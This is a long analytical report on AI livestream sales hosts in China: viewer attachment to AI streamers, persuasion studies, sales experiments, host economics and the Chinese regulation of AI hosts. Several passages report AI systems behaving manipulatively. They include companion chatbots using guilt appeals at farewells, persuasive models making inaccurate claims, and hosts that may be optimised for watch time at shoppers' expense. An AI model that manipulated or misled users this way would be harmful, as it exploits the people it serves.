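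How AI hosts themselves perform in sales data is the subject of the next section.

### Attachment to an AI that everyone knows is an AI

Neuro-sama's fans are a good test of whether viewers stay fond of a host when they know it is software. Neuro-sama's developer, known as Vedal, appears in streams and discusses its programming openly.

Viewers still became attached to Neuro-sama. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 99% were fond of it, 98% found its streams comforting, and over half felt sad when it had technical trouble. About as many agreed that it was a technical project by excellent developers (72%) as called it a virtual friend (70%) or an "electronic daughter" in need of care (69%). Only 45% saw it as a program to test and explore.

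Several fans preferred having no human behind the character. A human performer may slip out of the role or retire, whereas Neuro-sama exists only as the character. Ye and colleagues argue that these viewers judge authenticity by consistency rather than by whether the host is human. Sympathy also attracted fans. At a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, a second AI character, many viewers thought it had received less than its fair share, and their indignation turned some casual viewers into committed fans. Ottilie's act as a put-upon employee on Twitch could draw on the same protective feeling.

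These percentages describe people who already liked Neuro-sama. The researchers recruited through fan groups and offered plush toys of the character as prizes, and more than half the respondents watched almost daily. The survey therefore shows that viewers can be attached to a character they know is an AI, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary viewers form that attachment, and even less of how often shoppers do.

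Forty-two percent of the fans had paid something, usually on special occasions, and 81% of those who paid said they wanted to express affection. Ye and colleagues compared chat records from 20 to 24 hours of ordinary streams by Neuro-sama with records from similar amounts by two human performers who also appear as animated characters. On Neuro-sama's channel, 85% of the messages that viewers paid to have highlighted tried to steer the stream with a new question or instruction, while over half of those sent to the human performers reacted to something already said. Of the people who chatted on Neuro-sama's channel, 1.59% paid for a message, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% on the human channels.

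Neuro-sama's income from paid messages also varied less from stream to stream than that of the two human performers. But the researchers excluded special events, when most of the paying fans said they paid, which may partly explain the steadier income. With only two humans for comparison, the gap in paying rates could also be due to differences in personality.

Neuro-sama's fans pay to make it do something, whereas shoppers pay for a product, such as a jacket, and can ask the host questions for free. But shoppers, like those fans, can probably grow fond of a host while knowing exactly what it is, so an "AI-generated" label may correct viewers' false beliefs about the host without making them less fond of it.

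### Persuasion in a private chat and in a crowded room

In some of the largest experiments on conversational AI, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 adults in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Conversation changed people's opinions more than a written message did. Replies dense with factual claims were the most persuasive, but the models and instructions that persuaded more also tended to produce more inaccurate claims.

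Changing someone's opinion on policy is different from getting them to buy face cream, and most participants had no reason to think the model was trying to sell them anything. But the same tension between persuasion and accuracy probably exists in selling, because a host sells more with a ready answer to every objection, and some of those answers will be wrong.

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, pressure users in a different way. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In about four in ten, the chatbot responded with an emotional appeal, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such appeals raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the appeals left them feeling manipulated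 and more inclined to quit the app.

Much of this depends on a private conversation. If an AI host answers three comments a minute, it gives 180 answers an hour, so in a room of 2,000 people more than nine in ten viewers get no answer. It can't spend ten minutes working on one person's doubts. Viewers also usually swipe away without saying goodbye, which leaves the host nothing to respond to.

The host can still ask everyone to stay for the next product, and can repeat the request all night. Baidu's controller is rewarded for watch time, so it could learn to favour actions that keep viewers watching longer.

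Persuasion also works differently in front of a crowd than in a private chat. Ottilie's tactic for friendly comments is to use one viewer's praise to persuade the others, which only works with an audience. But a viewer who knows that the serum is half the price elsewhere can also tell everyone, if the room operator's filter lets the comment through.

### A host at three in the morning

Parasocial relationships grow with repeated contact, and an AI host can offer far more of it than a person can. A livestream that runs around the clock also gives the platform more hours in which to recommend it. In a survey of Neuro-sama fans, 96% had first come across Neuro-sama through a video platform's recommendations.

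Late-night viewers may want company more than they want to shop, which is the assumption behind Li Jiaqi's idea of a digital double that keeps followers company overnight. The research on loneliness is mixed. Woods (2004), in *Loneliness, Solitude, and the Role of Viewing Involvement in Para-Social Interaction*, reports that earlier studies had linked loneliness to reliance on television but not to parasocial activity, and that researchers had often confused feeling lonely with being alone. Stein, in *Feeling Better…But Also Less Lonely?*, proposes that a television show might help someone feel connected on a particularly lonely evening without changing their lasting loneliness.

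If Stein is right, an overnight host could give real comfort for an hour, and the viewer would have the same reason to come back the next night. A viewer who does this with a television show may lose some sleep, but a sales host also gives them a few dozen prompts to buy on each visit. This is an inference. None of the 41 studies in *From Avatars to Algorithms* lists loneliness, time of day or total viewing time among its key variables, and the review found no study that followed viewers over a long period. A platform could test this by randomly varying the hours at which different viewers can enter AI-hosted rooms, then comparing their orders, returns and total viewing time.

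There is slightly more evidence on which viewers are susceptible. In a survey of 559 people that the review summarises, appealing features of AI hosts were associated with a stronger urge to buy on impulse, especially among respondents who were already impulsive. *How Can AI Virtual Streamers Gain Consumer Trust to Influence Purchase Intention* reports that a cute, lively host was associated with higher trust mainly among people with little interest in new things. The association was 0.323 for this group. For people with the most interest in new things it was 0.134, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

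The same survey found almost no association between age and purchase intention (−0.003), so it doesn't support the idea that older viewers are at particular risk because they are assumed to be less keen on novelty. But nearly half its respondents were in their twenties, and an online questionnaire for people who already watch AI hosts will miss many pensioners. Older viewers might well be easier to persuade if they have trouble telling an AI host from a person or are at home alone all day, but these studies provide no direct evidence for either possibility.

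There is even less evidence on minors. The youngest of the 12 fans Ye and colleagues interviewed were 18, including two still at high school, and the studies of AI hosts described here report no separate results for children. Research on adults who call an AI their "electronic daughter" is a poor guide to how a 13-year-old would respond to a host that sells around the clock.

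## What AI hosts do to sales

The most direct evidence on AI hosts' sales comes from *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail* (2025), by Yahui Liu, Shuai Yang, Lei Wang and Yanwen Wang, which covers two shops on Tmall, Alibaba's site for established brands. At a fashion retailer, human hosts raised sales, but AI hosts did little better than no livestream. At an online grocer, AI hosts sold considerably more once they could answer viewers' questions.

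### A fashion shop with and without hosts

The researchers compared sales of 328 fashion products before and after the retailer introduced AI hosts. AI hosts promoted 72 of the products, human hosts promoted 74, and the other 182 had no host, according to *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet*, an article from UBC, Yanwen Wang's university.

A plain before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because coats sell better in October whoever promotes them. The usual remedy is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in sales of products with a host and subtracts the change in sales of products without one:

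effect of the host = (hosted sales after − hosted sales before) − (unhosted sales after − unhosted sales before)

Suppose weekly sales of a coat rise from 100 to 130 after a shop adds an AI host, while sales of similar coats without a host rise from 100 to 127. The AI host's effect is 30 − 27 = 3 coats a week, even though sales rose by 30. If sales rise from 100 to 150 with a human host instead, the human host's effect is 50 − 27 = 23 coats a week.

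This works only if sales in both groups would have followed the same trend without any hosts. If the retailer gave the AI hosts its newest coats, whose sales were about to rise anyway, the formula would count that rise as an effect of the hosts. The paper cites a related method, generalised synthetic control, which builds a weighted mix of unhosted products whose past sales closely match those of the hosted ones. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a retailer may know things about next month's sales that past sales don't show.

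Human hosts raised sales significantly. UBC describes the AI hosts' improvement over no host as small, and it was not statistically significant according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Nanjing Audit University's *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper in the journal of Information Systems* (2025). Yanwen Wang told UBC that there was "no lift in sales at all" unless businesses improve how AI hosts interact with customers. That claim is a little too strong, because with only 72 products, the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few percent, which might be enough to pay for a cheap host.

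The result is still surprising, because livestreams in general seem to sell a lot. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *The Power of Livestream Shopping*, followed 2,851 sellers on Taobao who started livestreaming between September 2019 and June 2020. Using a variant of difference-in-differences, they estimate that livestreaming raised a seller's total revenue by 105.9%. Price may have been part of the attraction, since the same product cost 7.3% less in the stream than in the shop.

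Zhang and colleagues also found that 46.2% of the extra revenue came through the sellers' ordinary online shops, and that even products that never appeared in a stream sold better. If the fashion retailer's AI hosts in the Tmall comparison had a similar effect on the 182 products without a host, the subtraction removed part of the hosts' true effect. The formula could also overstate the shop's gain, because a host might persuade a shopper to buy one coat instead of another.

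### Answers, prizes and a better voice

The second Tmall study was a field experiment at a new online grocer. The researchers started with a basic, cartoon-like AI host and gradually added features. These are the gains that UBC reports, with a last column calculated from them:

| Added feature | Units sold | Revenue | Revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time answers to questions | +25% | +86% | +49% |
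| Lottery during the stream | +17% | +70% | +45% |
| Human-like voice, improved looks | Smaller gains | Smaller gains | Not reported |

In the experiment, only the AI host that answered questions in real time sold as well as human hosts. The survey of 410 viewers in the previous section found nearly the reverse, with looks mattering most. The experiment deserves more weight because it measured sales, the researchers controlled what the host could do, and people may be poor judges of what makes them buy.

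The lottery is a different kind of improvement, because viewers may stay and order to win a prize without trusting the host any more than before. The revenue figure also doesn't subtract the cost of the prizes.

Revenue rose much more than units, which is odd. Shoppers may have switched to more expensive groceries. If the average item had cost 20 yuan, it would now have to cost about 30. Good answers could well persuade someone to buy a better olive oil, but a lottery gives shoppers no information about the products, and it produced almost the same jump. Several large orders may also have raised revenue sharply, since a new shop has few sales.

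The gap might also come from the statistics. Researchers often analyse the logarithm of sales plus one, because zero has no logarithm. When a product that costs 30 yuan makes its first sale, this measure rises by 0.69 for units (from log 1 to log 2) and by 3.43 for revenue (from log 1 to log 31), about five times as much. If the team used this measure and many groceries had weeks with no sales, the revenue percentages would be much too large. UBC does not explain the gap, and the abstract gives only the 25% and 17%, which are the safer figures.

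The hosts in these studies were probably primitive by today's standards. Neither UBC nor the abstract gives dates for the experiments, but the paper's manuscript number is lower than that of another the journal received on 20 February 2023, so the team had probably submitted the first version by then. If so, the fashion data come from 2022 or earlier, around or before the launch of ChatGPT. The grocery experiment could be later if the team added it during revision.

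The finding that AI hosts add almost nothing to sales comes from an early generation of hosts at one fashion shop. The finding about answers probably matters more now, because language models have since improved most at answering questions. But it comes from a single new grocer, and UBC gives no margins of error.

### An assistant beside a human host

AI can also answer questions while a person does the selling. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such an assistant on a large Asian livestream platform in February 2021. Over five days, 65,902 randomly chosen consumers had access to the assistant and another 66,297 did not.

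The assistant appeared as an icon in the room. It read viewers' comments, and when someone seemed to want product details, a coupon or help with an order, it waved and offered to answer. Viewers could also tap the icon. The assistant answered in a private chat, using the product page, the seller's returns policy and the discounts in that room.

| Outcome | Change with the assistant | Rough 95% range |
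|---|---|---|
| Clicks on products | None detectable | – |
| Products added to the basket | None detectable | – |
| Orders | +3.00% | 0% to +6% |
| Spending | +10.95% | +3% to +19% |
| Return rate | −12.55% | −22% to −3% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the paper's standard errors. Even with 132,199 people, the gain in orders is barely distinguishable from zero, so a study of 72 coats had little chance of detecting an effect of that size.

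Because clicks and baskets did not change, the assistant seems to have helped at the last step, when shoppers decide whether to pay for what they have found. Spending per order also rose by about 8%. This makes it more plausible that some of the grocer's extra revenue came from more expensive purchases, although 8% is much less than 49%.

The drop in returns suggests that the extra orders were not simply rash ones. The drop may be small in absolute terms. The average return rate in the paper's data is 3.8%, so if that average covers everyone who bought something, the assistant prevented about one return for every 200 items. The random draw also supports this result less strongly than the others, because only buyers can return goods and the assistant influenced who bought. The researchers tried matching similar buyers and modelling the decision to buy, and still found lower returns with both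 methods.

The assistant helped most when shoppers had little information. For new products with no sales history, returns fell and orders rose by about 5%, though the evidence for the rise in orders is weak. Other products showed no clear change in either. Orders also rose by nearly 5% in rooms with popular hosts but not in rooms with less popular ones, probably because a host with thousands of viewers has to ignore most of their questions. An AI host that answers aloud would also have to ignore most of them, so a merchant with a busy room might gain more from adding a private assistant than from replacing the host.

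Consumers who used the assistant bought much more than the control group, and those who had access but never used it bought less. Keen shoppers ask more questions and also buy more, so neither difference measures the assistant's effect. A vendor that compared users with non-users would greatly exaggerate that effect.

Si Xie of George Mason University found a larger effect in data from more than 70,000 Chinese livestreams. Introducing an AI assistant raised sales by about 18%, but the gain steadily shrank (Costello College of Business, *Would you rather buy from a cuddly chatbot, or the "Lipstick King"?*, 2025). Xie attributes the decline to the assistant's answers improving so quickly that viewers left sooner, which may have reduced impulse buying. The 3% is the safer estimate because the assistant was assigned at random.

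Xie suggests that the tools' owners could adjust how fast the assistant learns so that viewers stay longer. But a shopper who gets a good answer and leaves has been well served, so this change would increase the merchant's sales by making the assistant worse for shoppers. Because shoppers may leave once they have a good answer, better language models won't necessarily sell more.

### Realistic faces and cartoons

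Other experiments indicate that a host's looks matter, although the grocer's results suggest they matter less than its answers. *Who Sells Better* (Ma, Huang and Dennis, 2024) compared a cartoon host with one that had a highly realistic human face and voice. The realistic host sold better across several types of product. It put people in a better mood and led them to rate the product's quality more highly.

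The second effect is a little worrying, because the host's face contains no information about the product. But the result probably reflects what people said they would buy, since the paper's keywords include "willingness to buy".

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* supports the same ranking with a much larger sample. In its field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, realistic virtual influencers outperformed less realistic ones. The outcomes included clicks on links and plays of at least three seconds, which are real behaviour, but watching for three seconds is still far from placing an order.

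Xie gives the opposite advice, which is to replace humanlike figures with cuddly mascots that viewers can't bring themselves to leave. A realistic host may make a product look better, while a mascot may keep people watching longer, but no experiment described here compares how many orders each produces. A merchant with a limited budget should probably spend it on improving the host's answers before changing its appearance.

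### Luo Yonghao against his own clone

The best-known sales figure for an AI host comes from a stream by Luo Yonghao's AI clone on 15 June 2025. TechNode reports that it drew more than 13 million views and generated a gross merchandise value (GMV) of over 55 million yuan in just over six hours, which works out to about 9 million yuan an hour, or about 4 yuan per view.

Luo had hosted a sales stream in person on the same platform in May. TechNode says the clone beat that stream in several electronics and food categories, which is a narrower claim than beating it overall. An unconfirmed figure puts the May stream's sales at just over 50 million yuan in about four hours, or about 12.5 million an hour. If that figure is right, the clone sold about 10% more in total but about a quarter less per hour.

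Neither comparison is fair, because the streams differed in length. Viewers who come for the event tend to arrive early, so later hours usually sell less. Suppose Luo's 50 million yuan in sales came from four successive hours of 14, 13, 12 and 11 million, an average of 12.5 million an hour. Two more hours at 10 and 9 million would have brought his total to 69 million and lowered his average to 11.5 million. In this hypothetical case he would still outsell the clone, but by less than his four-hour average suggests.

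Wang and Wu's *AI vs. Human Live streaming Host* gives hourly audience counts for three AI and three human streams on Douyin. Over the first six counts, each human host's audience shrank by about a third. Among the AI hosts, one also lost a third of its audience, one lost 80%, and one lost almost nobody until later. The largest AI stream fell from 1,357 viewers at the first count to 814 at the eleventh.

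Six streams are far too few to establish Wang and Wu's conclusion that AI hosts hold an audience better than human hosts do, and the paper's tables give different endurance scores for the same human hosts. The counts are still a reason not to compare average sales per hour between a short stream and a long one.

Luo's fame also helped the clone, since some people would have watched no matter what he was selling. So even if the clone had matched Luo exactly, the result would be weak evidence about ordinary AI hosts.

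The stream was also a novelty. According to TechNode, it was the first time an AI host had stood in for a leading Chinese influencer for a whole stream. Mo Daiqing, an analyst quoted by China Daily, says that AI hosts feel fresh but find it hard to form real emotional connections with fans. Novelty could draw a large audience once, but it would help much less by the tenth stream, for which no comparable figures seem to be available.

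Baidu had a strong interest in a high sales figure as well, and it could decide how prominently to promote the stream. The date helped too, since 15 June is three days before the peak of the "618" shopping festival. Discounts and product selection could also explain why some categories did better than in May. The 55 million yuan is a total before returns.

The stream does show that many people will place orders with a clone of somebody they know. Baidu could compare the clone with Luo by choosing one of them at random to host each week, keeping the hours, products and discounts the same, and counting the orders that buyers don't cancel or return.

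### What an extra hour is worth

An AI host doesn't need to sell as much as a person to be worth using. A merchant's profit from an hour on air is roughly:

profit = orders × share of orders kept × margin per order − running cost

In the first section's example, a human host costs 200 yuan an hour, an AI host costs 30, and the margin on each order is 20 yuan. Suppose buyers return 40% of orders, so an order is worth 12 yuan on average, and the AI host gets a quarter fewer orders than a person would in the same hour.

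| Hour | Orders with human host | Orders with AI host | Profit with human host | Profit with AI host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 4 | 3 | −152 yuan | 6 yuan |
| Ordinary | 40 | 30 | 280 yuan | 330 yuan |
| Busy | 100 | 75 | 1,000 yuan | 870 yuan |

With these numbers, the human host becomes the better choice at about 57 orders an hour. Below that, the money an AI host saves outweighs the orders it loses. This fits a prediction by Ashley Dudarenok, the founder of a digital consultancy, who told AsiaOne that human hosts won't disappear completely but the less successful ones will need better tools or another occupation.

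The same reasoning explains why AI hosts appeal to small shops. Zhang and colleagues estimate that livestreaming brought a median-sized seller 2,937 yuan of extra revenue over six weeks. At 200 yuan an hour, that would pay for less than 15 hours of a human host, even if the goods cost nothing. Small sellers therefore have to present their own goods, find a very cheap host or not livestream at all.

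By making longer streams cheap, AI hosts may also ease a conflict between hosts and brands. In data from nearly 75,000 Chinese livestreams in 2021, Xie and two colleagues found that a product earned more the longer it stayed on screen, but that the stream as a whole then earned less. According to Costello College of Business, this is because shoppers like variety. A shop with an AI host can extend the stream to give each product more time without dropping others. But if the host only repeats a dozen pitches, as Ottilie does when nobody comments, the extra hours won't offer much variety.

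The formula wrongly treats every order in the stream as a gain. Taobao counts an order as a livestream sale if the buyer places it through the stream's product list. If a regular customer who meant to buy socks anyway happens to order them through the stream, the host gets credit for the sale.

Suppose an AI host takes six orders between three and four in the morning. The merchant's records show a profit of 6 × 12 − 30 = 42 yuan. If four of those buyers would otherwise have ordered after breakfast, the host has added only two orders, and the merchant has lost 6 yuan. This could have happened at the fashion shop on Tmall, where AI hosts may have taken plenty of orders while total sales hardly changed. It would also explain why merchants keep using hosts that add little, since they can't easily see the morning sales that the host's orders replaced.

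The sales credited to a host can also understate its effect. A shopper may see a jacket in the stream and buy it from the ordinary shop page the next day, so the host gets no credit for a sale it caused. Zhang and colleagues found a large share of the extra revenue in ordinary shops, which suggests that this is common with human hosts. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI hosts.

Vendors' claims, such as JD's 30% rise in off-peak conversion rates, are hard to use in this calculation because the value of a percentage increase depends on baseline sales. If a quiet room has 100 viewers an hour and 2% of them normally buy, a 30% increase means 2.6 orders instead of 2. At 12 yuan an order, the difference is worth about 7 yuan, which wouldn't cover a running cost of 30 yuan. In a room with 1,000 viewers, it would be worth about 72 yuan, which would cover the cost. Baidu's claim that GMV rose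 by 62% has the same weakness, and it also doesn't account for returns.

JD's total of 70 million yuan in sales over four hours of the 2026 "618" festival doesn't show how much AI hosts added, because there is no estimate of what the same shops would have sold without them. The sixfold rise in merchants using AI hosts is also weak evidence that the hosts sell well. JD told AsiaOne that adoption surged within three months of the service becoming free, and merchants have little reason not to try a free service, especially when household spending is weak and margins are tight.

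### Newer models and missing measurements

No published field experiment seems to have tested a sales host built on a 2026 language model. Chen did not measure Ottilie's effect on conversion, and Tannenbaum's 2026 trial tested a text assistant on shopping websites. Technical difficulty does not explain the gap, because a platform that can run a randomised experiment on a chatbot could run one on an AI host. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments on seven uses of generative AI at an online retailer, with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects each. In September and October 2023, one of them tested a chatbot on 44,000 consumers who asked questions before buying.

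Newer AI hosts probably sell better than those in the fashion study because they can answer a much wider range of questions, and answering questions is what let the grocer's AI hosts match human ones. A good AI host now probably sells about as much as an ordinary human host in an ordinary shop, and considerably less than a star. This is a guess that relies heavily on one experiment at one grocer, so a well-run trial could easily overturn it.

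Returns could change estimates of AI hosts' effect on sales more than any other factor. The assistant in the 2021 trial lowered returns, but it privately answered people who wanted information while a human host did the selling. An AI host does the selling itself, and Baidu's controller is rewarded for orders with no listed penalty for returns. If a host raises orders by 25% but the return rate rises from 40% to 52%, the merchant ends up with the same number of kept orders and pays to handle more parcels.

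Repeat buying is just as uncertain. The assistant trial lasted five days, and the retailer's experiments on generative AI also measured short-run effects. The first night's GMV doesn't show whether a shopper got a sensible answer and may come back for years, or feels tricked by a false story and may never return.

A platform could measure all of this by randomly choosing the weeks in which each shop may use an AI host. It would need to count sales across the whole shop, wait for returns and follow the buyers for some months. Switching the host on and off by the hour would be easier but misleading. If a shopper bought at three in the morning, with the host on, instead of at nine, with it off, the experiment would record one more sale with the host and one fewer without it. That would show a difference of two sales even though the total had not changed.

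## What Chinese rules require of AI hosts

Chinese law allows AI hosts to sell goods on two main conditions. The room operator must keep telling viewers that the figure on the screen is AI-generated, and the operator is liable if the use of that figure breaks the law. Both conditions come from the livestream measures (Order No. 117), which regulators issued in December 2025 and which took effect on 1 February 2026. Zhang reports that the order is the first to regulate virtual anchors in livestream commerce.

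Only three of the order's 69 articles mention AI. Most of the others are written as if the host is human, and some of their protections are lost when the host is software.

### A notice that stays on the screen

Article 37 applies to any livestream room operator who uses an AI-generated image or video of a person to sell. The operator must follow mandatory national standards, label the figure and continuously remind consumers that it is AI-generated. Continuous reminders matter because shoppers who join late would miss a notice shown only at the start.

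The order does not specify the wording, size or position of the AI label. Li Ying, a deputy head of Shenzhen's market regulator, suggested the sentence "this content is AI-generated" in an interview with 深圳新闻网 (2026), *直播带货新规 深圳市场监管权威解读《直播电商监督管理办法》*. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun recommend clear, prominent and lasting text next to the figure in *《直播电商监督管理办法》解析系列（中）* (李玉峰 and colleagues, 2026), their commentary on what operators must do.

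Article 37 covers images of people, but not voices or words. The order's definition of livestream commerce includes audio-only streams, so read literally, the article requires no notice for an AI host in such a stream. It also requires none for a human host who reads out a language model's answers. China's general labelling rules partly fill the audio gap because they cover synthetic audio. The omission of human hosts may be harmless, since a person still chooses whether to say the line.

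An operator that "manages or uses" an AI figure is liable if the figure's use breaks any law or rule, unless another law provides otherwise. Han Kun's lawyers say that operators can lower their costs by using AI but are still liable. The order also covers livestream rooms outside the big platforms, so an operator can't avoid liability by moving the stream to a merchant's own app or a private WeChat group.

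It can still be hard to tell who the operator is. A brand may hire an agency to run its room, and the agency may subcontract the scripts to one company and the broadcast to another. Han Kun lists several questions that the order leaves open, including whether the middle company is responsible for its subcontractors, and whether regulators will go by the contract or by who had real control. AI hosts make these questions more pressing. Jisi, the vendor in Hangzhou, says its team is involved in every line its host speaks. It could therefore count as an operator of its customer's room if regulators go by control, though it may be only a software supplier if they go by the contract.

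### False claims and borrowed identities

Article 34 bans false or misleading claims about a product's performance, quality, sales, user reviews, awards or qualifications. A separate paragraph bans using AI to invent or spread false commercial information, or to impersonate somebody in order to sell.

The general ban is probably more useful than the paragraph on AI deception against an AI host's mistakes. Suppose a language model generates a claim that a cream contains an ingredient it doesn't have. The claim is a false statement about the product, and the general ban does not mention intent. But an operator might argue that the paragraph on AI deception doesn't apply, because nobody set out to invent the claim.

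Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told 中国妇女网 (2026), in *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担*, that labelling an AI host removes only the liability for failing to label. The operator is still liable for false claims and fake goods. This seems right, because the label tells viewers that the host is AI but doesn't correct what they have been told about the product.

Advertising law adds duties for people who endorse products, but these are hard to apply to AI hosts. Under Article 35, a stream usually counts as an advertisement if a person with some influence, other than the seller, recommends the goods in their own name or image. An invented host is not a person, so it cannot meet that description, but the stream may still count as an advertisement for other reasons. Zhi argues that a wholly invented figure is not allowed to endorse anything, because under the law an endorser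 should have tried the product. A clone of a celebrity is closer to an ordinary endorsement, at least if the celebrity agreed to it.

Article 17 also requires platforms to take effective measures against AI deception and impersonation by room operators and hosts. In a companion article on platforms, *《直播电商监督管理办法》解析系列（上）*, Han Kun's lawyers read this as covering AI-made promotional material, faked product results, false sales figures and reviews, and face-swapped celebrities. The order doesn't define "effective", so a platform can't be sure in advance how much checking is enough.

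### Which rooms platforms must watch

Article 13 requires platforms to monitor livestreams as they happen, with enough specialist staff for their size, and to act promptly on violations. Platforms can warn an operator, limit how many viewers they send to the room, or suspend the stream.

Under Article 11, platforms must also sort room operators into risk groups. They must use technical monitoring and live patrols for operators that have:

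- many followers
- large sales
- a highly influential host
- repeated violations
- products that affect consumers' life or health

Using an AI host is not on this list. A platform may add its own criteria, and Article 20 requires closer monitoring of rooms that attract many complaints. But a small clothing shop with an AI host on air all night could easily stay outside the high-risk group, because its sales and audience are small at any one moment and shoppers who don't realise a claim was false won't complain.

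The argument for leaving AI off the list is that monitoring should follow the harm, and a labelled host selling socks does little harm. The argument for adding it is that an operator can run one faulty script in a hundred small rooms, none of which looks important by itself. Grouping rooms by operator, as Article 11 does, helps only if one operator runs all of them. If a vendor supplies the script to a hundred merchants, the platform would see a hundred unrelated small shops.

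### Fines and lost traffic

Under Article 59, if an operator leaves out the AI notice, the market regulator first orders the operator to correct the problem by a deadline. The regulator imposes a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if the operator refuses or the case is serious, unless another law sets a different penalty. The same steps and amounts apply to platforms that neglect the monitoring duties in Articles 11 and 13 or the duty to prevent AI deception.

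The burden of these fines depends on how much a seller sells. Luo Yonghao's clone sold about 9 million yuan of goods an hour, so the maximum fine equals about 40 seconds of its sales. The small shop in the previous section earned 330 yuan in an ordinary hour with an AI host and would need 30 such hours to earn back even the minimum fine.

Giving operators a chance to correct a violation before fining them is reasonable for a shop that misunderstood the rule, but it gives other operators little reason not to hide the label. They can leave it off until regulators order them to add it. If hiding the label earned an extra 50 yuan an hour on a livestream that runs around the clock, an operator would keep 36,000 yuan after a month and might pay no fine. This example assumes that hiding the label increases earnings, which is a separate question.

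Losing its audience is a stronger threat to a large seller. When regulators notify a platform of a confirmed violation, Article 12 requires the platform to act under the law and its own rules, which can mean limiting traffic, suspending streams, closing accounts or blacklisting the operator. Li Ying describes this as the regulator's way to reach a livestream seller's lifeline. If a label is missing and no other law sets the penalty, Article 65 also lets the internet regulator impose the same range of fines and order a suspension of the service.

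The market regulator can penalize false claims, which breach Article 34, without waiting for an operator to ignore a correction order under these rules. It applies the penalties in the unfair competition law or, for false advertising, the advertising law.

### Duties that assume a person

The order counts only natural persons as hosts, so many duties about hosts, read literally, do not apply when the host is software.

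| Duty | Human host | AI host |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Operator checks the host's identity and qualifications and reports them to the platform before each stream | Platform checks only the operator, at least every six months |
| Training | Platform trains the host before the first stream and every year | Platform instructs the operator once a year |
| Review before the stream | Operator reviews what the host will show and explain | Same duty, but live replies don't exist yet |
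| Correction on air | Operator corrects slips, incomplete statements and poor wording | No express duty to correct the host |
| Reports to regulators | Platform lists hosts every January and July | Only the operator appears on the list |
| Blacklist | Platform can list the host and the operator | Platform can list only the operator |

Some of these differences hardly matter, since software has no identity card and wouldn't benefit from a training course. Others matter more. The identity checks don't reveal whose face and voice the operator of a cloned host is using. A platform that closes a room with a fake doctor can blacklist the operator, but the same face can appear the next day in someone else's room. The twice-yearly lists give regulators only the names of human hosts and operators, which may help explain why there seems to be no official count of AI hosts.

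Han Kun's lawyers count assistants and guests on camera as hosts. An unseen performer who plays an on-screen character probably counts too, because the definition covers people who promote goods directly to the public and does not require them to show their faces. The livestream would then have to meet the duties for human hosts and, if AI generates the character, Article 37 as well.

Article 31 requires the operator to correct a host's mistakes during the stream and record the corrections. The most important gap is that the literal text of this duty doesn't require anyone to watch the stream, and an AI host at three in the morning may have nobody watching it. Han Kun advises using a floor manager, an assistant or dedicated monitoring staff who can step in at once.

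Article 37 makes the operator liable for the AI host, but only when some other rule has been breached. It therefore doesn't extend the duty to correct human hosts to AI hosts. A false claim would breach Article 34 anyway, so the gap mostly affects statements that are incomplete or badly worded. For example, a host might truthfully recommend a cream for dry skin without mentioning that its fragrance can irritate sensitive skin. The operator would have to correct that omission on air if the host were human, but may have no such duty for an AI host unless the omission makes the claim misleading.

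Regulators could reasonably take a broader view, because the duty falls on the operator and is meant to protect viewers, who need the correction just as much when the speaker is software. The same article requires the operator to manage the room's interactions in real time and deal with illegal content. An AI host's answer to a comment is plausibly one of those interactions, though Han Kun's examples are viewers' comments and guests who join by video link.

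AI hosts could still be cheaper than human hosts if a person had to monitor them. In the first section's example, an AI host saved 170 yuan an hour. A monitor paid 100 yuan an hour would use up more than half of that saving in one room, but would cost only 10 yuan an hour per room if they monitored ten rooms. The requirement would mainly burden small merchants with a single room, unless the platform or the vendor supplied the monitor.

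An operator who reviews material before the stream can read Ottilie's 12 prepared pitches in a few minutes, but not the answers that the model will write during the stream. Han Kun recommends checking scripts in advance and telling hosts not to depart from them. Following this advice is easy with Baidu's option of fixed answers, but a language model that writes its own answers departs from the script every time somebody asks a question.

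The order also covers the vendor only partly. Its chapter on talent agencies covers companies that provide services to human hosts, including technical support, so it doesn't seem to apply to a company that supplies only AI hosts. The vendor may still count as an operator if it runs the livestream room in practice, and China's general AI rules may apply to it as a supplier of the technology.

### Labels on the screen and in the file

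The labels that Article 37 refers to come from a separate set of rules. Four Chinese agencies, led by the internet regulator, issued these labelling measures on 14 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025). The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

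The measures require both visible and embedded labels. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡 and colleagues, 2026), Han Kun's survey of Chinese AI rules, the visible label can be text, sound or a graphic, and the embedded label sits in the file's metadata (the data stored alongside the picture or sound). The embedded label includes the name or code of the company that supplied the AI service and a number that identifies the content.

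The AI service provider must add both labels. Baidu, for example, is the provider when a merchant uses its software to create a host. Article 37 makes the merchant responsible for the notice in the room. If the software adds a label and the merchant covers it with a coupon banner, the merchant has probably broken Article 37, even though Baidu met its own duty. For this reason 黄, in the guide for retailers, recommends that the contract with the vendor specify who adds which label.

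GB 45438-2025 is the mandatory national standard that sets out how to make the labels. Han Kun refers operators to it for the details of an AI host's on-screen notice. Article 37 requires compliance with mandatory national standards, so the standard binds merchants as well as software companies.

A label embedded in a file's metadata is less useful during a live broadcast, because viewers receive a continuous stream rather than a finished file. It becomes useful when somebody saves part of the broadcast and posts it as a short video. Article 35 generally treats such edited clips as advertisements. If an editor crops out the notice next to the host, a platform could still recognise the clip from its metadata, provided the label survived the editing. A clip made by filming the screen with another phone would not carry the original metadata.

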